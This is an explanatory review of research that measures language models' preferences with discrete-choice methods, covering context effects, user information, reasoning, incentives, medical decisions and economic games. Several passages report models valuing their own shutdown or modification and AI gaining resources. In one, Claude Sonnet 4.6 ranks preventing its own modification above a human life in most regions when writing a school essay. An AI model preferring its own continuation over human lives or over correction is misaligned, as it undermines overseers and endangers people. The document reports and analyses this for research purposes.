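Language models usually make choices as part of a larger task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the task changes their preferences. The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all now well behind the frontier. Each model answered the same paired questions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and in a neutral version with no task. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. The general patterns also held when they answered with a single token.

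In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues revisited an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4o mini consistently favoured countries in the Global North, roughly the richer industrialised ones. The experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes". The other two, democracy and life expectancy, had more factual answers. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, they tested whether the context changed the model's choices. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The rate was 40% for the subjective traits and 31% for the other two.

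On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers compared the effect of context with those of rewording and temperature. Context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, rewording in 3 of 30, and temperature in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce. The context effects also went in the same direction across models, with all five ranking the Global South higher than their own average in the video-blog script and lower in the neutral version.

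Significant differences were most common for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60) and least common for Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60). Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context. Less noisy answers, which correspond to a larger scale parameter, could also contribute, because they make a shift of the same size easier to detect.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context, which amounts to a latent class model with the classes known in advance. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The table shows which kinds of outcome moved most.

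| Type of outcome | Average change in rank | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human lives saved or extended | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own shutdown or modification | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI gaining resources or access | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events, such as nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a modification to itself ranked above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions. This happened for two regions in the video-blog script and for none in the other three contexts. The neutral version, which most earlier studies used, was atypical, since only Reddit's rankings differed more from those in the other contexts.

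Trhlik and colleagues also measured how the ratio of two outcomes' utilities changed between contexts, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This factor ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates always exaggerates the spread, but noise alone would produce a factor of 2.47 only if a typical ratio were wrong by a factor of nearly 1.5. That error seems too large for most outcomes, since each utility is estimated from 980 answers per context. At the 90th percentile the factor was 22, and many of these extreme cases probably involve dividing by a utility close to zero.

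Mazeika and colleagues call these ratios exchange rates and illustrate them with the number of lives in one region that equal one life in another. A ratio of utilities has that meaning only if utility rises in proportion to the number of lives. They found that utility rose with the logarithm of the number, so the factor of 2.47 doesn't translate directly into a change in their exchange rates.

The shifts may come from the models adapting to an audience. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what Reddit users would choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects. In either case, utilities measured with a bare question may not describe the model's choices when it writes a news article.

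Rank changes can also make small differences look large. In another test, nine models wrote free-form texts in the same five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotion and personality. The ranking of the models changed with the context, but the median score difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

### The user the model is choosing for

Information about the user had much larger effects in the hotel study. The table shows willingness to pay for club access, in Hong Kong dollars per night, for prompts that described no particular user, a student on a budget, or a business traveller whose company was paying. The last row gives the human estimates for all guests, leisure travellers, and business travellers.

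| | No information | Student or leisure | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | No estimate | 92,562 |
| People | 437 | 411 | 513 |

Business travellers in the human survey valued the club about 25% more than leisure travellers did, but GPT-4o valued it about 80 times as much for the business traveller as for the student. Swapping the order of the two rooms changed the models' estimates for the club by only 9% to 18%.

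Part of the increase for business travellers comes from a lower weight on price, which raises willingness to pay for every feature by the same factor. But the business description multiplied GPT-4o's willingness to pay by 9.4 for club access and by only 1.5 for free cancellation, so the relative importance of the features must also have changed.

A user's past choices had similar effects. After three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room, the willingness to pay for club access rose 6-fold for Llama, 8-fold for GPT-4o and 10-fold for Gemini. Examples of cheap choices usually lowered the estimates, but a single clear example of a cheap choice raised GPT-4o's estimates for every feature except the minibar.

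An assistant should choose differently for a student and an executive, so these shifts don't show that a model's preferences are unstable. A mixed logit fitted to choices pooled over many users would mostly describe the model's predictions of what those users want. The average of the estimated distribution would also be a poor summary. For Llama, the midpoint between the estimates for the student and the business traveller is about HK$4,800 a night for club access, which is far from both.

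### Reasoning written before the choice

Written reasoning can make preferences vary even when the prompt stays the same. As Sun and Zhang showed, a model's overall choice share is the average of its choice probabilities at the deciding token. If g is the text written before the decision, then

P(A) = Σ Pr(g) P(A | g)

P(A | g) = exp(u(A, g)/τ) / ( exp(u(A, g)/τ) + exp(u(B, g)/τ) )

where u(A, g) is the score of option A after the text g, and τ is the temperature. This has the form of a mixed logit, with each possible text in the place of an individual. The link to mixed logit is an inference from Sun and Zhang's result, which they prove for a different purpose.

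The amount of mixing depends on how much the text a model writes before choosing affects its choice. In Sun and Zhang's nappy experiment, GPT-4o usually wrote only a few words before naming a brand. The variance of its choices averaged 0.1109 across the 16 prices, while the variance of the recorded probabilities was 0.0046. The opening words therefore accounted for about 4% of the variance, so using an ordinary logit, which leaves them out, makes little difference. When a model reasons at length and decides before giving its label, nearly all of the randomness can come from the reasoning.

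Unlike a true mixed logit, this average can violate regularity. McFadden and Train assume that people's tastes exist before they see the options, so the distribution of tastes cannot depend on the menu. A language model writes its reasoning after reading the menu, so a new option can change that reasoning.

In an invented example, a shopping agent reasons about quality half of the time and about price the other half. It picks the better product 90% of the time after reasoning about quality and 10% of the time after reasoning about price, for an average of 50%. Adding a decoy makes quality more noticeable, so the agent reasons about quality 80% of the time. Even if the decoy takes 2% of the choices, the better product's share rises to about 73%. This breaks regularity, even though the choice after each kind of reasoning follows a logit rule.

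Buchanan and Foster compared four small models with and without reasoning. The table shows the estimates without reasoning first, then those with reasoning. The last column is the advantage of the label "A" divided by the scale, which expresses that advantage in percentage points of expected return.

| Model | Risk aversion β | Scale κ | Advantage of "A" in score | Advantage of "A" in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
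| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 2.63 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.38 → 1.52 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.72 → 2.13 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 0.30 → −1.14 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

Reasoning made the models more decisive but also more sensitive to position. After reasoning, labelling an option "A" affected Llama's choices as much as adding 14 percentage points to its return, in an experiment where returns ran from 2% to 18%. Qwen's bias switched to "B". Buchanan and Foster suggest that reasoning may introduce path dependence, where an early remark in favour of one option shapes what follows, or may rationalise a bias the model already had.

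Reasoning raised or lowered risk aversion, depending on the model. For a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, Llama needed the return to rise to almost 14% to make up for an increase in standard deviation to 35%. With reasoning, it needed only 11.8%. These four models were only told to explain their choice, so models trained to reason may respond differently.

### Repeated choices by the same "person"

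A 70% share for the car could mean that every commuter drives 70% of the time or that 70% of commuters always drive. One answer from each person fits both accounts equally well. Two answers can distinguish them, because 58% of people would give the same answer twice in the first case and everyone would in the second. A mixed logit uses such repetition by multiplying the probabilities of one person's T choices before averaging over weights:

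P(i₁, …, i_T) = ∫ L(i₁ | w) × … × L(i_T | w) f(w) dw

Survey respondents often make repeated choices. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 561 people in the UK each faced six choices in each of three experiments about home heating. They used a mixed logit as a benchmark for language models that imitated the respondents.

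Studies of a model's own preferences usually lack repeated choices of this kind. Buchanan and Foster sent each question in a separate session, so nothing carried over from one answer to the next. Researchers have to create the "individuals" by asking many questions under the same wording, task or user description and treating that condition as one chooser. Trhlik and colleagues did this with their five contexts. They knew which context produced each answer, so they could fit each context separately and didn't need to estimate a hidden distribution.

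Reasoning is harder to hold fixed because a model normally writes new text for every question. A researcher could ask the model for a general statement of its priorities, then place that same statement before many choices. With an open-weight model, the researcher could also generate many pieces of reasoning for one question and read the label scores after each. This would show the distribution of score gaps for that question without assuming its shape.

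Buchanan and Foster, Reusens and colleagues, and Trhlik and colleagues used models with one set of utilities or weights per condition. Chawla and colleagues came closer to a mixture, concluding that several latent orderings predict a language model's preferences better than one.

### Variation in scale or in tastes

Even repeated choices leave one ambiguity. Choices reveal only the product of the scale and the preference weights, and this remains true when both vary between choosers. Suppose that a logit model gives these coefficients for the same language model under three prompts:

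| Prompt | Coefficient on return | Coefficient on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 |

Between prompts 1 and 2, both coefficients double. The scale may have doubled, or the weights on return and risk may both have doubled. Between prompts 1 and 3, the ratio of the coefficients changes, so the relative weights must have changed. But the weight on return may have doubled at the same scale, or the scale may have doubled while the weight on risk halved.

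*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* proposes a model with separate random terms for scale and tastes. It responds to researchers who argue that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes is variation in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. Hess and Rose reply in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that such models cannot separate the two, because multiplying a random scale by random weights just produces another distribution of coefficients. Any improvement in fit comes from that distribution being more flexible.

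In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) reach the same conclusion for a wider set of models, including latent class models. If a model assumes that coefficients rise and fall together only because of scale, its estimate of scale variation will also include all correlation from other causes. Hess and Train also show that an ordinary mixed logit can allow for scale variation if its coefficients are allowed to correlate.

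Many software packages assume by default that coefficients are uncorrelated. Hess and Rose warn that this assumption implicitly fixes the scale, so real differences in scale will look like extra differences in relative tastes. The problem is likely to be serious for language models, since reasoning can change their scale greatly. The constant for position bias should also be allowed to vary, because a change of scale would multiply it along with the other coefficients.

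Hess and Rose exempt differences in scale that a researcher can tie to something measured. A known change in temperature would qualify.

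## Whether estimated utilities predict other behaviour

Researchers usually test a fitted utility function on more questions of the same kind. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, held out some pairs of outcomes and checked how well the utilities predicted the models' choices between them. But the held-out questions had the same wording, the same two labels and the same request for a preference as the rest. Anything besides the utilities that influenced the answers would have affected both sets alike, so this test could not detect it.

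A program that always picked the more pleasant-sounding sentence would pass this test, but its utilities would not predict which charity it would recommend or how carefully it would write a report. A prediction about a different kind of behaviour, such as McFadden's BART forecast, is harder to get right by accident.

Such tests are also harder to interpret when they fail, because the researcher has to assume how a preference would show up in the new behaviour, and that assumption may be wrong even if the estimated utilities are accurate.

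### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested whether language models do better work when the reward is an outcome they prefer. The seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889.

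The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. For example, Kimi K2.5 might write one essay to save 60 African elephants and another to save one cockroach.

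Three other language models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. They picked a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, and the rest were ties. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided pairs, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The average utility gap between the two outcomes was 2.18. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 1, a model with that gap picks the preferred outcome 94% of the time in a questionnaire.

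The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the quality of the work could change at all. In the first, both prompts promised healthcare at a children's hospital, and one also urged the model to make its best effort. In the second, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. The third compared a harmful outcome with a competition that had no sponsor, after removing refusals. The table's final column gives the share of measured text features, such as length and variety of vocabulary, that moved in the direction the judges favoured.

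| Entry counted as the winner | Share of decided pairs won | 95% interval | Features that moved the judges' way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| Urged to make an effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| Called "world-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

Urging the model to make an effort reliably improved its work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer. Grant abstracts were about five words longer for preferred outcomes, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

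The researchers conclude that paired choices do not identify the kind of "desires" that motivate people and animals, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern.

### How much the missing effect shows

Preferred outcomes have at most a small effect on writing quality. The judges tied on more than half of the pairs, so even a win rate of 53.6%, the top of the interval, would mean only about three more wins than losses per hundred pairs.

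The models also had room to improve. Their essays for preferred outcomes were no better than their essays for the children's hospital, winning 48.6% of decided pairs, and urging the models to make an effort easily produced better essays than the hospital did. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. The researchers also tried a coding test, where models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% for none. This adds little, because urging the models to make an effort had not raised their scores on that test either.

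The researchers found no improvement in models' entries when they offered a prize, even when the prize was saving 1,000 people. This counts against the objection that a utility maximiser might try equally hard for high- and low-ranked prizes because low-ranked outcomes are often still good. Saving one cockroach ranks near the bottom, for example, but it may be better than saving nothing. If effort has no disutility for a model, a utility maximiser would do its best for either prize and produce equally good entries, but it would do better with a prize than without one.

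Political policies are different, because a model may oppose a low-ranked policy. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. The researchers traced this excess over chance to the policy questions, where the models seemed to write worse when the prize was a policy they disliked. That would be a weak link between utility and effort. Across all pairs, each extra unit of utility gap raised the preferred outcome's odds of winning by an estimated 3%, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 14% rise.

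The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes changed the models' work in the same kind of competition, and that the models seldom expressed doubt in their written reasoning. The first reply is less convincing than the second because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so a model may write worse when a prompt mentions one, whether or not it believes the offer.

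Training could also make the quality of a model's work independent of its preferences. Developers reward good answers whatever the purpose of the task, so a model may work equally hard for every sponsor, just as a doctor with strong political views may treat all patients equally well. Its preferences could still affect its decisions. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

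The suggestion that misaligned preferences may be harmless is therefore too strong. A model that ranks one nationality above another may translate equally well for both and still give biased advice to an aid agency. The results also cover only models below the frontier, because the researchers could not afford to test the most capable ones.

### Naming a favourite in free text

Mazeika and colleagues had reported a more positive result. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The researchers then checked whether each answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of matches rose with the models' general ability and exceeded 60% for the largest models.

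The remaining mismatches are weak evidence against the utilities. A logit chooser with ten options whose utilities are one unit apart picks its favourite only 63% of the time and its second favourite another 23%. The mismatches should therefore mostly fall on options with nearly the highest utility, but the published score counts only exact matches, so it can't be used to check this.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models "increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions". The experiment is weaker evidence for this than their wording suggests, because it changed only the format of the answer. The paired questions and the open-ended question both ask what the model would prefer, and its answers have no effect on any painting. A painting's fame could also explain the match, since a model that has read a lot about one painting may choose it in pairs and also think of it first.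 Researchers could test this by checking whether the fitted utilities predict the open-ended answer better than a count of how often each painting appears in ordinary text.

### The costs behind medical decisions

A medical decision depends on the chooser's beliefs as well as its values. A doctor who treats a patient after an ambiguous scan may think the illness is likely, or may think it unlikely but be afraid of missing it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated beliefs from values by asking a language model for the probability of illness in one session and for a decision in another. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

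If p is the probability the model gave, the expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. To minimise expected loss, a model should rule the illness out when its probability p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used a logit model in which lower expected loss makes an action more likely, and found the losses that best explained each language model's decisions. As in other logit models, only the ratios between the losses are meaningful.

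They then counted how often each model took the action with the lowest expected cost. The table compares the costs the models reported when asked with the costs fitted to their decisions. For the last column, the researchers added the true probability of illness to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
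| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, and most overstated the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm. But the comparison with fitted costs favours the fitted ones, because Yamin and colleagues apparently fitted and scored them on the same decisions. Some models deferred almost every time in some conditions. A fitted deferral cost near zero reproduces that pattern, but so would a program that always defers without weighing anything. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of a rule that always predicts the most common decision.

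Yamin and colleagues also used the fitted costs to predict how much the total cost of a model's decisions would fall when they told it which costs to apply. The calculation keeps the model's probabilities, replaces its fitted costs with the instructed ones, and doesn't use the new decisions. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, so the fitted costs contained information about how the models would respond to an instruction.

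The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the instructed costs with costs fitted to the new decisions. This fit uses the decisions it is meant to explain, so it is not a forecast, but it suggests that most of the original error came from the models following the instruction imperfectly. DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to move too far.

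The fitted costs failed a similar test with probabilities. If a model has stable costs, giving it the true probability of illness should change only its beliefs, and the fitted costs should predict how much its decisions improve. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. They also deferred less when the prompt contained their own estimates from the other session, which in principle told them nothing new, so it is hard to regard the fitted costs as fixed values.

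### Fairness and patience in economic games

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimated utilities for open-weight models in two economic games. In the dictator game, the model offers another player a share p of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish model offers nothing. The fixed part of utility is

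V(p) = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − h × max(2p − 1, 0)

where g is the dislike of getting more than the other player and h is the dislike of getting less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − g and an equal split is worth 0.5, so a chooser with g above 0.5 prefers to share equally.

Estimated g was about 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cook and colleagues cite human averages below 0.5 for both weights, so most of the models showed stronger inequality aversion than people typically do. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so there was no variation to fit.

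The size of the pot hardly affected the offers, but they varied too much with the model's role in the game for any single value of g to predict them all. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% when advising a player, 29% when the prompt addressed it as a player, and 51% when the prompt described the game from outside and asked it to play one of the roles.

Cook and colleagues also rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, and both Llama 4 models then offered nothing. Their preferences may still be stable, since a person who shares with a stranger may see no reason to give money to a bank. But the formula includes only how the money is divided, so it cannot represent the difference between a stranger and a bank. A utility function fitted to the original game would therefore fail to predict the trade even if the model cared consistently about fairness between people.

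Another experiment found a connection between the two versions. The researchers measured how a model's internal activations differed between prompts about the currency trade that called for fairness and ones that called for self-interest. When they added this difference to the activations during the ordinary dictator game, the model's offers shifted considerably, which suggests that the models represent fairness similarly in both settings. However, the difference came from prompts that named fairness or self-interest, so the experiment does not validate the fitted utilities.

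The second game was a job search. In each round, the model could accept a permanent job at the offered wage, or collect unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. A patient worker waits for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received in the next round. The larger models usually had a clear threshold, while the smallest accepted almost any offer.

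The implied discount factors averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 and were much less stable than the estimates of fairness. For the same model and wording, their standard deviation was typically 0.2 to 0.3 across different wages, benefits and chances that the game would end. Describing the problem as a job search raised the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 compared with describing it as the sale of a financial asset.

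In the job-search version, each round was a day, so a discount factor of 0.5 would make a dollar received in a week worth less than a cent today. The models may instead have used a rough rule for what counts as a good wage, which would appear as extreme impatience in the calculation. Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex. That is plausible, but the two games also measure different preferences, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

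### Recovering a preference that researchers installed

Researchers can train a language model to follow a known utility function and then check whether the estimator recovers it, which they can't do with human subjects because their true utility functions are unknown. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios, one with a risk aversion β of 0.0001 and the other with 0.0045. They then estimated β from the models' choices on menus that were not in the training data.

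| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | 95% interval | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 | 4.3 standard errors |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 | 3.5 standard errors |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but the intervals calculated from its standard errors exclude both. The misses are tiny in practice. In the earlier example of a portfolio with a 10% return whose standard deviation rises from 30% to 35%, changing β from 0.0045 to 0.00456 changes the return needed to offset the extra risk by only about 0.02 percentage points.

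The misses may come from the training rather than the estimation. Training only approximates its target, so the second model's actual risk aversion may be 0.00456. The standard errors reflect only how far the scores depart from the quadratic formula. The experiment tests the training and the estimator together, so it cannot show which of them caused a miss.

The test is also easy, because the training pushed the score gaps towards the quadratic formula and the estimator then fitted the same formula to the score gaps on similar menus. Its success shows that the regression recovers β when the formula is true. A model without this training may not follow the formula, and the regression would still produce a β for it as long as its scores respond to return.

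A model that ranks portfolios by return divided by standard deviation is indifferent between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and an 11.67% return with one of 35%, which implies a β of 0.0046. It is also indifferent between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with one of 20%, which implies a β of 0.0133. No single β describes this model, but the regression would still produce an estimate, and its value would depend on the menus.

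The trained models show roughly how well the formula fits when it is nearly true. It explained 99.9% and 99.4% of the variation in their score gaps, compared with 88.6% for the original Llama 3.1 8B.

They could also support a stronger test than Buchanan and Foster's, which used only portfolio menus. Researchers could ask the two copies to buy insurance, manage a simulated account or advise a client, in prompts that never mention a standard deviation. Because training gave the copies different attitudes to risk, the more risk-averse one should buy more insurance and hold safer investments. If the two behaved alike, that would suggest that even a utility function that fits almost perfectly may apply only in the format in which the model learned it.
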